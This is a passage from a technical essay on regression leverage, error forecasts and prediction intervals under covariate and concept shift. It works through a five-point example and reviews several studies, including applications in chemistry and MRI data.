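At input 20 the line predicts 14.88. Raising the outcome at input 10 by one unit would raise that prediction by 2.12 units, because the line pivots and its movement grows with distance from the pivot. The leverage h_0 at input 20 is 5.32, so on Huber's scale the prediction is worth 1/5.32, or about 0.19, of an observation. A single noisy measurement at input 20 would give a much more precise estimate of the true line there than the whole training set does. h_0 passes 1 at an input of about 10.3, just beyond the largest training input.

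### The expected error of one case

If the model is correct and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the law for fresh outcomes at the training inputs also holds at a new input. The error again consists of the new case's noise and the weighted noise of the training examples, all independent, and the squared weights now sum to h_0:

expected squared error = σ²(1 + h_0)

Replacing σ² in the law with its estimate s², which is 0.293 for the five points, gives a forecast. The forecasts are 0.45 at input 8, 0.73 at input 12 and 1.85 at input 20. Their average is 1.01, about twice the PRESS/n of 0.511. For deployment inputs of 3, 4 and 5, the average forecast would be 0.36.

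If the noise is also normally distributed, the same quantity gives the standard prediction interval, ŷ_0 ± t s √(1 + h_0), where t is a quantile of Student's distribution. The 95 percent interval is 4.0 ± 1.9 at input 4 and 14.9 ± 4.3 at input 20.

The forecast cannot fall below σ². Only the excess over σ² depends on where the input lies, and it shrinks as the training set grows. If the training data contained each of the five examples a hundred times, with independent noise in every copy, h_0 at input 20 would fall from 5.32 to 0.053, and the expected squared error would be only 5 percent above the noise variance. With enough data, the forecast is therefore barely above σ² even at twice the largest training input, which is right only if the relation is still a straight line there.

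### Forecasts when the noise is uneven

The noise in real data often varies from case to case. The prices of expensive houses, for instance, tend to be less predictable than those of cheap ones. Rohlfs designed a forecast for this situation that covers both sources of overfitting, forbidden knowledge and specialized training. Specialized training shows up as a large h_0 when a deployment case has an extreme value on an input that hardly varied among the training examples.

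If training example i has noise variance σ_i², the expected squared error of deployment case j is

σ_j² + Σ h_ji² σ_i²

The analyst knows neither set of variances. For the training examples, Rohlfs uses v_i = e_i²/(1 − h_i), which corrects each squared residual for the amount by which fitting shrinks it. For the deployment case, whose residual doesn't exist yet, Rohlfs regresses the v_i on the same inputs as the main model and lets this second regression predict the noise variance. Any least-squares prediction from these inputs is a row of H_o times the outcomes fitted, so the predicted variance is Σ h_ji v_i. Adding the two parts gives

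forecast for case j = Σ (h_ji + h_ji²) v_i

When the deployment inputs are the training inputs, the average forecast reduces to the mean of e_i²(1 + h_i)/(1 − h_i).

The five-point example is far too small for this method, but it shows how the method can fail. The fifth example has a tiny residual, so its v_i is 0.08, while examples 2 and 3 have values near 0.6. The second regression therefore fits a noise variance that falls as the input grows, and at input 20 it predicts −0.15. The full forecast there is 0.33, compared with 1.85 if the noise is assumed to be even. The full forecast can also be negative, since h + h² is below zero for any weight between −1 and 0.

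### How well the forecasts matched

Rohlfs tested the method on simulated data in which 45 independent, normally distributed inputs had the same coefficient but very different spreads. Noise made up about 42 percent of the outcome's variance, which was scaled to 1. For each of 1,000 training samples, Rohlfs fitted 45 regressions, starting with the most variable input and adding the others one at a time, and checked each regression on 10,000 new cases.

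The second test used brain scans of 283 people from Ithaca and Toronto. The regressions predicted a score of executive function (memory, mental flexibility and self-regulation) from up to 50 principal components of the scans, which are the combinations of image values that vary most across people. Rohlfs drew the training subjects at random 1,000 times. The figures below are averages over all repetitions and model sizes, and the simulation shown has even noise.

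| Data | Training cases | Training error | Test error | PRESS/n | Forecast | Test cases with h_0 > 1 | Their test error | Their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50 | 0.326 | 1.511 | 1.684 | 1.501 | 46.6% | 2.218 | 2.202 |
| MRI | about 71 | 0.219 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 30.4% | 1.895 | 1.798 |
| MRI | about 142 | 0.284 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 4.6% | 1.290 | 1.308 |
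| MRI | about 212 | 0.306 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 1.3% | 1.409 | 1.310 |

In the MRI data, the forecast and PRESS both come close to the actual error for the test set as a whole, so the forecast adds little there. It is more useful for groups of unusual cases. PRESS gives no estimate for leverages above 1, because no training example can have leverage that high. Even at moderate leverages, Rohlfs found that the leave-one-out errors of training examples were a poor guide to the errors of test cases with similar leverage. The forecast followed the test error closely at every level of leverage.

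In the MRI data, the executive score has a variance of 0.47, so guessing the average score for everyone would give a mean squared error of about 0.47. Regressions trained on 71 subjects had almost twice that error on average, and four times that error on subjects with leverage above 1. An analyst could have forecast this from the new subjects' scans before giving any of them the psychological test.

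Results for single training samples vary considerably around these averages. Rohlfs also measured the typical gap between predicted and test error for single samples. Across the simulated configurations, it averaged 16.6 percent for the forecast and 17.2 percent for PRESS/n. In the MRI data, it was 22.4 and 24.7 percent. The forecast's advantage over PRESS/n was larger for the most overfitted models. In the worst configuration, the gap was 88 percent with the forecast and 160 percent with PRESS/n.

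Forecasts for individual cases are weaker still. A squared error can't be negative, but 8.6 percent of the forecasts in the main simulation and 4.2 percent in the MRI data were. Much of an individual error comes from the case's own noise, which no function of the inputs can predict. Rohlfs therefore recommends grouping cases by leverage and forecasting the average error of each group.

Another set of simulations shows that leverage should not be compared across models. With 950 true inputs, 1,250 training cases and even noise, test cases with leverage above 1 had a mean squared error of 0.348, lower than the 0.493 for all test cases. These averages pool models of different sizes, and only large models, which leave out fewer of the inputs that matter, produce leverages above 1. The forecast still matched the error in this group because it also includes the estimated noise, which is smaller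 for larger models.

In all of these tests, the training and test cases came from one population. The abstract claims consistent performance on test samples, "even those that differ substantially from the training set", but the paper puts samples from other populations outside its scope. Its evidence still has some relevance to covariate shift. Test cases with leverage above 1 are selected on inputs alone, so they differ from the training set in p(x) but have the same p(y | x). The shift is mild, though, because the training population also produces such inputs. Another limitation is that the true relation in the simulations is linear everywhere.

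### Averaging over a shifted batch

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, start from the case that Rohlfs sets aside, a covariate shift in which the analyst already has the deployment inputs. For a correct linear model with even noise, they prove that the expected squared error is

σ² + (σ²/n) · trace(S_train^-1 S_test)

where S_train is X'X/n and S_test is the corresponding matrix for deployment inputs. This is the law σ²(1 + h_0) averaged over the deployment inputs. The average of x_0(X'X)^-1 x_0' over a batch equals the trace of (X'X)^-1 times the average of x_0'x_0, and dividing X'X by n moves the factor 1/n to the front. For the deployment inputs 8, 12 and 20, the trace divided by n is 2.44, the mean of the three leverages.

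Without a shift, the two matrices are equal, the trace is k, and the formula gives σ²(1 + k/n), the fixed-X error that C_p estimates. A shift therefore adds (σ²/n)(trace − k) to this error. In the five-point example, the forecast of 1.01 is the sum of C_p, which is 0.41 and covers fresh outcomes at the training inputs, and 0.60 for the move to the new inputs. If a model has no intercept and its inputs are centered at zero in both training and deployment, doubling every input's spread in deployment would quadruple the trace.

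A common alternative is importance weighting, which gives more weight to errors on labeled cases whose inputs are common in deployment. It doesn't require a correct model, but it does require labeled cases that resemble the deployment cases. Xu and Tibshirani note that it works poorly when the two sets of inputs hardly overlap. Reweighting the five examples can't show what happens at input 20. The trace formula can still give a forecast there because it assumes that the modeled relation holds at that input.

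Many fitting methods have no such formula, including the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. For these methods, Xu and Tibshirani use a parametric bootstrap, a simulation in which the analyst treats the fitted model as the truth. The analyst draws artificial outcomes from the fitted model at both the training and the deployment inputs, refits the model to the artificial training outcomes, and measures its error on the artificial deployment outcomes. The estimate is the average error over many repetitions. In a variant, the analyst estimates the fixed-X error from the real data, as C_p does, and uses the simulation only to estimate how much the error differs between deployment and training inputs. For least squares, the average of either estimate is exactly the value in the formula.

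The paper compares these estimates with cross-validation in simulations where the deployment inputs are shifted away from the center of the training inputs. The simulations use 100 training cases for the linear models and 200 for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the results for the variant as percentages of the mean actual error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average difference but not in the average absolute difference.

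| Model | Inputs | Average difference: cross-validation | Bootstrap | Average absolute difference: cross-validation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10 | 77% | 7% | 77% | 47% |
| Lasso | 10 | 45% | 4% | 46% | 39% |
| Lasso | 50 | 48% | 6% | 48% | 33% |
| Logistic with lasso | 10 | 45% | 11% | 45% | 33% |
| Logistic with lasso | 50 | 54% | 23% | 55% | 48% |

The bootstrap removes most of the systematic error that cross-validation makes under a shift. A single estimate can still be far off, because it estimates an average over all the training outcomes that might have occurred, while any particular model has its own coefficient error, which distant inputs magnify. The percentages in the table are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how large the errors are. For the least-squares settings, the trace formula implies that cross-validation should underestimate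 the true error by roughly a third to two fifths, well below the table's 77 percent.

These results assume a correct model. Xu and Tibshirani also fitted a linear logistic model to data in which the outcome depended on the squares of some inputs. None of the estimates then resembled the true error under a shift. Xu and Tibshirani regard this as a drastic test and a warning about misspecified models.

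For their test on real data, they used a lasso model to predict violent-crime rates in US states from 1977 to 2014 from 42 demographic inputs. They split the data in three ways, 200 times each, and measured the mean squared difference between the estimated and the actual test error. When they assigned state-years at random, every method came within about 0.006. When they kept each state whole and assigned states at random, the mean squared difference was 0.572 for cross-validation and between 0.415 and 0.473 for the bootstrap versions. When they grouped similar states, so that the training and test states differed as much as possible, it was 0.904 for cross-validation and between 0.561 and 0.710 for the bootstrap versions.

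Knowing the deployment inputs helped, but even the best version left about 60 percent of the mean squared difference under the largest shift. Xu and Tibshirani think the relation between demography and crime probably also differs between states, which would be a concept shift. In a further test, they trained on six states, including California and Texas, and predicted each of the others in turn. The bootstrap estimate was closer to the actual error than the cross-validation estimate for every state.

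The bootstrap was also applied to a neural network that classified corrupted photographs. The bootstrap's estimates followed the actual error rates about as well as two scores designed for classifiers did. This method refits the network and does not use leverage.

### Prediction intervals that widen with leverage

An analyst who wants a range for each outcome instead of an average squared error can use conformal prediction, which doesn't assume normal noise or even a correct model. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a model to one part of the data and records the absolute errors on a separate part, the calibration set. A 90 percent interval then extends above and below each new prediction by approximately the 90th percentile of those errors. All the intervals have the same width, so they tend to be too wide for typical inputs and too narrow for unusual ones.

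Fadnavis (2026), in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, corrects this with the factor from the error law. The analyst divides each calibration error by √(1 + h), takes the percentile q of the scaled errors, and gives a new case the interval

ŷ_0 ± q √(1 + h_0)

Using the leverages from the five-point line, the interval at input 20 would be 2.3 times as wide as the interval at input 4. If the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, the widths approach those of the textbook interval as the amount of data grows.

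The intervals contain at least 90 percent of new outcomes on average, for any model and any weighting by leverage. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The weighting affects which cases get wide intervals, but the guarantee of average coverage doesn't depend on it. In a simulation with 30 inputs, 300 training cases and constant noise variance, weighting by leverage reduced the coverage gap between low-leverage and high-leverage cases from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1, without changing the average width.

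On real data the correction did much less. For a dataset of computer activity, the gap fell from 18.9 to 18.8 points, and for a superconductor dataset it rose from 12.0 to 12.2. With 21 inputs and 8,192 cases, the average leverage in the computer data is about 0.005 even if only half the cases are used for training, so √(1 + h) hardly differs from 1. Fadnavis suggests dividing the standard deviation of the leverages by their mean and expecting the correction to help when the ratio exceeds 1, but the computer data had the highest ratio of the four datasets tested, 2.96. The ratio measures how unequal the leverages are, but not whether they are large enough for the correction to make a difference.

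An extended version also estimates the size of the noise at each input, using a small random forest trained on the residuals. This version reduced the two gaps to 7.5 and 2.1 points. Most of the uneven coverage in these datasets therefore came from sources the leverage factor does not capture.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability, so the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds. Fadnavis shows that the analyst can restore it by also weighting the calibration cases by the ratio of deployment density to training density at each input, if this ratio is known. The ratio is rarely known in practice, and no finite ratio exists where deployment inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs. Without it, the analyst can still widen the intervals by √(1 + h_0), which Fadnavis calls a "conservative heuristic". The intervals then grow with distance from the training data, but no theorem guarantees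 that they grow enough.

### The Williams plot and the evidence from chemistry

Fadnavis asserts in the blog post *Leverage and Influence* that the leverage of the raw inputs often matches the difficulty of a prediction, even when the model is not linear. Chemists have relied on a similar idea for years. They build models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its structure, and they call the region where a model can be trusted its applicability domain. According to *QSAR Models for Climate Impact Assessment*, guidance from the European Chemicals Agency requires a clearly defined domain, but there is no single method for defining it.

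A popular choice is the Williams plot, which plots each compound's standardized residual against its leverage. A vertical line marks the leverage threshold 3(p + 1)/n, which is three times the average leverage for a model with p descriptors and an intercept. Horizontal lines mark residuals of ±3 standard deviations. *Computational prioritization of multi-target inhibitors*, a recent search for molecules that block two enzymes, places a compound outside the domain if it falls beyond any of these lines.

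For the five-point line, this threshold is 1.2, and the deployment inputs 12 and 20 both have leverages above it. For an unmeasured compound, only the leverage can be computed, because a residual requires an outcome. Combining the leverage and residual criteria can make the plot look more predictive than it is.

In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026), Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues trained a model on 740 compounds to predict, on a logarithmic scale, how readily a drug passes from the blood into the brain. They tested it on 212 other compounds. The root-mean-square error was 0.435 for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside it. They conclude that the domain's boundary marks the limits of the model's reliability.

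But only nine of the 13 were outside because of their leverage. The other four were outside because the model had predicted them badly, so their large errors are not evidence for the boundary. If the plot used the standard deviation of the test residuals, 0.473, the prediction for each of the four was off by more than 1.4 units. On that assumption, the four account for at least two thirds of the squared error in the outside group, and the nine high-leverage compounds had a root-mean-square error of at most 0.66. Moving the four to the inside group raises that group's error to at least 0.47, which leaves a modest difference based on nine compounds.

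The model was also gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, rather than linear regression. The leverages therefore describe where a compound lies among the descriptors, not the weights behind its prediction. Tiwari and colleagues split the compounds at random within bands of the outcome, so the test set was not shifted.

Rakhimbekova, Madzhidov and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Comprehensive Analysis of Applicability Domains of QSPR Models for Chemical Reactions*. They used four datasets of chemical reactions to test how well different definitions of the domain identify bad predictions, meaning those with errors more than three times the model's root-mean-square error. They tested leverage with the standard threshold and with a threshold tuned by cross-validation, both times on the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

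Three other methods identified bad predictions best, although no method was best on all four datasets. The first used the disagreement among the trees of the forest. The second used the variance of the predictions from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a full distribution for each case. The third used a classifier trained to recognize cases that the model had predicted badly in cross-validation. Leverage with a tuned threshold also did well on some datasets, but methods with fixed settings, including the standard leverage rule, detected far fewer of the bad predictions.

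Rakhimbekova and colleagues also tried the best-ranked methods on an outside set of 105 reactions, where the model failed on a group of reactions involving one kind of chemical fragment. Used alone, neither the disagreement among trees nor the trained classifier flagged any reaction in that group. A simple rule flagged reactions in that group by rejecting any reaction whose reacting atoms and their immediate neighbors form a pattern absent from the training data. Leverage can also miss a fragment that occurs in no training reaction. Such a fragment gives a column of zeros in X, so least squares cannot estimate its coefficient. Once the analyst drops the column to make X'X invertible, the fragment has no effect on h_0.

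## Errors that leverage cannot see after a shift

Leverage misses a new chemical fragment because the model has no usable column for it. But a model with every relevant column can still fail after a shift that leaves h_0 unchanged. Splitting the expected squared error at a deployment input into its sources shows which failures leverage can forecast.

### Four sources of error

Let f(x) be the average outcome at input x under the relation that held during training, and g(x) the average under the relation that holds in deployment. A pure covariate shift leaves the two equal. Let b̄ be the average of the coefficients b over repeated draws of the training noise, with the training inputs fixed. The error on a deployment case with noise ε_0 is then

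y_0 − x_0 b = ε_0 + [g(x_0) − f(x_0)] + [f(x_0) − x_0 b̄] − x_0(b − b̄)

The first bracket is the error from concept shift, C_0. The second is the error from misspecification, M_0, which is the gap between the old relation and the model's average prediction. The last term, x_0(b − b̄), is the effect of training noise. It equals Σ h_0j ε_j, where h_0j is the prediction's weight on training outcome j, and its variance is σ² h_0, as in the forecast for a correct model. Both kinds of noise average zero and are independent of each other, so squaring and averaging gives

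expected squared error = σ_0² + (C_0 + M_0)² + σ² h_0

where σ_0² is the noise variance in deployment. Leverage determines only the last term. Misspecification does involve the hat-matrix weights, since M_0 = f(x_0) − Σ h_0j f(x_j), but it also involves f(x_0), the truth at an input for which no one has an outcome.

| Source | Term | What determines it | Effect of more data at the same training inputs |
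|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ_0² | Scatter of deployment outcomes | None |
| Variance | σ² h_0 | Inputs and training noise | Shrinks towards zero |
| Misspecification | M_0 | Shape of the true relation | None |
| Concept shift | C_0 | Change in the relation | None |

C_0 and M_0 are summed before squaring, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. The forecast s²(1 + h_0) sets both to zero. Misspecification that worsens the fit inside the training range still raises the forecast, because it enlarges the residuals and therefore s², but misspecification that appears only at new inputs does not affect it.

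### A relation that flattens beyond the data

Suppose the true relation in the five-point example follows the fitted line up to input 10 and stays at 8 after that. At input 20 the model predicts 14.88, which is 6.88 too high, so the squared error is about 47. The squared error forecast from leverage was 1.85, and the 95 percent prediction interval, 14.9 ± 4.3, does not contain 8.

More data of the same kind would make the forecast worse. With a hundred copies of each training example, the forecast falls to about 0.19, while the squared error stays near 47. The extra copies make the estimate of the line very precise, but that line doesn't apply at input 20.

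The leverage of 5.32 at least marked input 20 as unusual, but the same failure can occur where leverage is not unusual. The five training inputs leave a gap between 4 and 10, and input 7 lies in the middle of it. Its leverage is 0.2 + 9/50 = 0.38, the same as that of input 1, which is a training input. Both are three units from the mean, and leverage in a straight-line model depends only on that distance, not on how far away the nearest training example is. If the true relation dipped to 1 at input 7, the model would still predict 6.04 there, for a squared error of about 25.

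### A correlation that breaks

Leverage does better when a shift changes how the features combine. Take a model without an intercept and with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation across 1,000 training examples is 0.99. Then

X'X = 1,000 × [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 1,990 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of only 10. Each input has a squared length of 2, so the leverages are

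h(1, 1) = 2/1,990 ≈ 0.001 and h(1, −1) = 2/10 = 0.2

Each feature is one standard deviation from its mean in both inputs. Only the combination differs, but the second input has 199 times the leverage of the first. If the correlation disappeared in deployment, the average leverage would rise from 0.002 to about 0.10, but checking each feature's mean and variance would not reveal the change.

The forecast rises much less, from about 1.001σ² to 1.2σ². If the linear model is correct, 1,000 examples are enough to estimate even the poorly covered direction fairly well. So a broken correlation is easy to detect here, and it does not add much error if the model is correct and includes both features.

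Dropping one of two nearly identical features can cause large errors after a shift, even though it may look harmless in training. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first feature, with a coefficient of 1, and the model contains only the second. The fitted coefficient is then about 0.99, and the mean squared error in training is only 0.02 higher than for the correct model. At (1, −1), the model predicts −0.99 instead of 1, a squared error of almost 4. The leverage of this input in the smaller model is 0.001, the same as for any other input whose second feature is one standard deviation from its mean.

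### A labeling rule that changes

Suppose the outcomes in the five-point example are grades that inspectors assign, and new guidelines add c points to every grade. The inputs don't change, so H and H_o don't either. At input 4, the leverage is 0.20 and the forecast is 0.35, whatever c is. But the squared error grows with c² and is about 100 at c = 10. Because the inputs don't limit c, the error has no upper bound.

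PRESS can't detect this change either, because it uses only the old outcomes. No calculation from the training data and the deployment inputs can detect it, since both are the same whether or not the change occurs. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out more generally that if the two distributions may differ arbitrarily, the data do not determine the target prediction problem. They assume covariate shift to make the problem solvable.

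That assumption concerns only the measured inputs, so it can fail even when nobody's behavior has changed. If rural houses tend to have older wiring and the model has no column for wiring, then houses of the same measured size and age sell for less in the countryside, even though buyers value wiring as they always did. The difference in wiring is a covariate shift, but because wiring is unmeasured, it changes the relation between the measured inputs and the price, which is a concept shift.

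Once some deployment outcomes arrive, leverage provides a baseline for the errors. Dividing each squared error by s²(1 + h_0) compares it with the value expected from noise and variance alone. If squared errors at input 4 are near 9 when the expected value is 0.35, a lack of training data there does not explain them, and the analyst should check whether the relation has changed or the model is wrong.

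### How much does the variance term matter in practice?

In large datasets σ²h_0 is often tiny, which raises the question of whether the one term that leverage governs ever matters. Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, built a method on the premise that it does. They consider a linear model whose inputs may be the activations that feed the final layer of a neural network. For a correct model with training inputs X and test inputs Z, they prove that the total squared error against the noiseless test outcomes is

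σ² Σ_i Σ_j (λ²_z,j / λ²_x,i) · cos²(angle between e_x,i and e_z,j)

Here e_x,i are the principal directions of the training inputs, e_z,j are those of the test inputs, and each λ² is the total squared spread along the corresponding direction. The double sum equals the trace of (X'X)^-1 Z'Z, which is the sum of the test cases' leverages. It is large when the test inputs vary a lot along a direction where the training inputs hardly vary, as along (1, −1) above. Eyre and colleagues call this "Spectral Inflation".

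Their remedy, the Spectral Adapted Regressor (SpAR), deletes the model's coefficient along some of the test directions. Keeping a direction adds the variance along it to the error. Deleting the direction removes that variance but adds a bias equal to the squared true coefficient times λ²_z,j. It is best to delete exactly those directions where the variance is at least as large as the bias. Since the true coefficient is unknown, SpAR uses the estimated one and deletes a direction if the estimated bias is less than about 10.8 times the variance. The ratio of the two is the squared number of standard errors between the estimated coefficient and zero, so this rule amounts to a significance test that keeps a coefficient only if it is more than about 3.3 standard errors from zero. The spread of the test inputs cancels out of the ratio, so the test inputs affect the result only by determining which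 directions SpAR examines.

A simulation with two features shows how much SpAR can help. The features had variances of 5 and 0.00001 in the training data and 1 and 40 in the test data. Least squares had an average squared error of 2.54 million. When the outcome depended almost entirely on the first feature, SpAR reduced this to 2.8. When the outcome depended mostly on the second, SpAR still reduced the error, but only to 159,000, because it deleted the direction that now mostly determined the outcome.

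The gains on real and semi-real data were far smaller. The task in SkillCraft is to predict the reaction times of video-game players from leagues absent in training, and in Communities and Crime it is to predict crime rates in held-out states. RCF-MNIST and ChairAngles-Tails both involve predicting the rotation angle of an object in an image. PovertyMap comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. Its task is to predict a wealth index from satellite images of countries without training labels. The table gives averages for networks trained in the ordinary way. The settings for the two tabular datasets and PovertyMap are taken from earlier work.

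| Dataset and measure | Original network | Final layer refitted by least squares | SpAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCraft, root-mean-square error | 6.27 | 6.88 | 6.05 |
| SkillCraft, worst group | 8.93 | 11.16 | 8.32 |
| Communities and Crime, root-mean-square error | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| Communities and Crime, worst group | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| RCF-MNIST, root-mean-square error | 0.155 | – | 0.154 |
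| ChairAngles-Tails, root-mean-square error | 6.79 | – | 6.75 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.793 | – | 0.794 |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.497 | – | 0.512 |

The comparison with the refitted layer provides the clearest evidence for the variance term. On SkillCraft's worst group, exact least squares had an error of 11.16, and deleting the imprecise directions cut it by a quarter. The improvements over the original networks are mostly smaller than the variation between repetitions. On PovertyMap's worst group, for instance, the gain is 0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. After Eyre and colleagues tuned the original networks' training settings, SpAR slightly increased the average error of the ordinary networks on both tabular datasets, though it still reduced error on SkillCraft's worst group.

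On PovertyMap, Eyre and colleagues found much more spectral inflation in images from new countries than in new images from the training countries, so the inputs had moved into poorly covered directions. Yet SpAR hardly changed the overall correlation. The same roofs and roads may indicate different levels of wealth in different countries, which would be a concept shift. *WILDS* notes that economies and cultures may differ significantly across borders. The overall drop in correlation is also small to begin with. A network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) had a correlation of 0.868 on validation images from the training countries and 0.830 on images from ten held-out countries.

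In RCF-MNIST, color tracks the rotation angle in the training images, and that relation is inverted in the test images. A network that has learned to rely on color makes errors because this relation has changed, and SpAR improved the ordinary network by only 0.6 percent. Eyre and colleagues say that SpAR's effect under concept shift is unknown. They add that a network's internal features may not undergo a covariate shift even if its original inputs do.

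### Importance weighting and the need for overlap

Importance weighting can account for misspecification, which the leverage forecast assumes away. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting each left-out error by the ratio of deployment density to training density at that input. For ordinary least squares, the leave-one-out version is a weighted PRESS:

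(1/n) Σ w(x_i) · (e_i / (1 − h_i))², with w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

The proof is to write the average of w(x) times the error over training inputs as the integral of p_train(x) · [p_deploy(x)/p_train(x)] · error(x). The training density cancels, leaving the average error over deployment inputs for a model fitted to n − 1 examples. This argument does not require a linear model, a correct model or squared error, but it does require p(y | x) to stay the same, so the weighted average cannot detect concept shift.

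Suppose half of the deployment cases in the five-point example lie at input 10 and the rest are spread evenly over inputs 1 to 4. The fifth example then has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others have weight 0.625 each. The estimate rises from 0.511 to 0.694, and 72 percent of the new estimate comes from the leave-one-out error at input 10.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method by fitting straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs were centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The researchers used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the examples in the fit itself, from no weighting to full weighting. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best possible choice each time would have given 0.069, so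 weighted cross-validation removed almost all of the avoidable error for this misspecified model.

The ratio w(x) must be finite, so the training density must be positive wherever deployment cases occur. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore call their setting "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few training examples rather than none. Input 20 in the five-point example lies outside this setting.

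Even with overlap, the weights can be very unequal. Suppose training and deployment inputs both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and their means are two units apart. The average squared weight over the training inputs is then e⁴, or about 55. A standard rule divides the number of examples by this average, which makes 1,000 weighted examples equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones. At a distance of three units they are equivalent to about 0.12, so the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one or two extreme examples. If the means are equal but the deployment variance is at least twice the training variance, the average squared weight is infinite. Leverage changes much less under the same shift. In a model without an intercept, doubling the variance of every input doubles the average leverage. This stability comes from assuming that the line continues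 unchanged into the sparse region. Importance weighting doesn't require this assumption, but its estimate depends on whichever training examples lie in that region.

Analysts can also use the weights to fit the model, and Zhang and colleagues explain when this helps. If the linear model is correct, weighted and unweighted least squares estimate the same coefficients, and if the noise variance is also constant, the weights only add variance to the estimates. If the model is misspecified, unweighted least squares estimates the best line for the training inputs, while weighted least squares estimates the best line for the deployment inputs. A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues average the fits from several powers so they don't have to pick one. The right amount of weighting depends partly on how wrong the model is, which leverage does not measure.

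*Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (Fan, Guo and Shi, 2025) studies a family of flexible methods that includes kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curves. These methods learn at the best possible rate without weights if the density ratio has an upper bound, but they may not if it has none, so the paper adds weights to correct this. The guarantee still weakens with heavier weights. For one intermediate combination of smoothness and model flexibility, cutting the guaranteed squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data if the ratio is bounded, and 100 times as much if only its moments are. Clipping the largest weights introduces some bias but brings the rate arbitrarily close to the one for bounded ratios.

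*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) extends such guarantees to cases where the true relation lies outside the set of functions the method uses. It too truncates large weights and assumes that a density ratio exists. The theory therefore covers misspecification combined with a shift, but not deployment inputs in regions the training distribution never reaches.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, show that the estimator with the lowest worst-case error is a linear transformation of the best estimator for the training distribution. The transformation depends on the two matrices of input spread that also appear in the trace formula, and it accepts some bias to reduce variance, much as SpAR does. This approach needs no density ratio, but it assumes that the same coefficients are best for both distributions.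 That assumption holds if the linear model is correct, but fails in the flattening example, where the best line up to input 10 has a slope of about 0.68 and the best line beyond it is flat.

### Assumptions that the training data cannot supply

Each of these methods requires an assumption, either that the training data cover the inputs met in deployment or that the fitted relation still holds there. Some such assumption is unavoidable because infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset equally well and disagree elsewhere. The data alone therefore provide no basis for choosing among them at a new input.

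The five-point example makes this concrete. Take the fitted line and subtract

0.0000074 · (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 10)

The product is zero at every training input, so the new curve matches the line at all five. Between inputs 1 and 10 it stays within 0.014 of the line. At input 20 the product is 930,240, and the curve passes through 8, while the line passes through 14.88. With this much noise, detecting a difference of 0.014 would take thousands of examples near the input where the curve and line differ most. Even with those examples, a slightly different curve would create the same problem.

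The argument also covers interpolation, since a curve can dip between two neighboring examples. Extrapolation can still be justified by knowledge from outside the table of measurements. For example, an engineer can predict how far a metal spring will stretch under an untested force because physics establishes that stretch is proportional to force up to the spring's elastic limit. Other kinds of data could be added to the table, such as the elastic limits of other springs, but predictions for cases missing from the larger table would still need outside knowledge. A neural network is also a function fitted to data, so good behavior throughout training does not by itself establish good behavior in situations unlike the training ones.

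A good fit makes the extrapolation more likely to be right if the analyst already considers simple continuations more probable than complicated ones. That preference is usually reasonable, but it is still an assumption. Newton's mechanics fitted observations very well for two centuries, yet it fails at speeds near that of light. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, reweighting also introduces strong and "highly extrapolative" assumptions of its own.

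Leverage still shows, in one precise sense, where a prediction depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose the true relation stays within a distance d of some straight line, at the training inputs and at the new one. The weights in a row of H_o reproduce any straight line exactly, so the misspecification error M_0 can be at most d(1 + S), where S is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This limit is 2d at input 4, where S is 1, and 4.64d at input 20, where S is 3.64. S can never exceed √(n h_0), so low leverage guarantees that the model will not greatly magnify small departures from linearity.

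The product n h_0 is a better marker than h_0 of how much a prediction relies on the linear form. Copying the training data a hundred times reduces h_0 at input 20 from 5.32 to 0.053, but n h_0 stays at 26.6 because the input is as far from the data as before. An analyst should therefore compare a case's leverage with the training average, even when the leverage itself is too small to affect the forecast.

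The reply has limits. The guarantee requires a value of d that holds at the new input, and we can't determine that value from the training outcomes. Leverage can also be moderate in the middle of a gap, as it is at input 7. And a labeling rule can change at the center of the data, where leverage is lowest.

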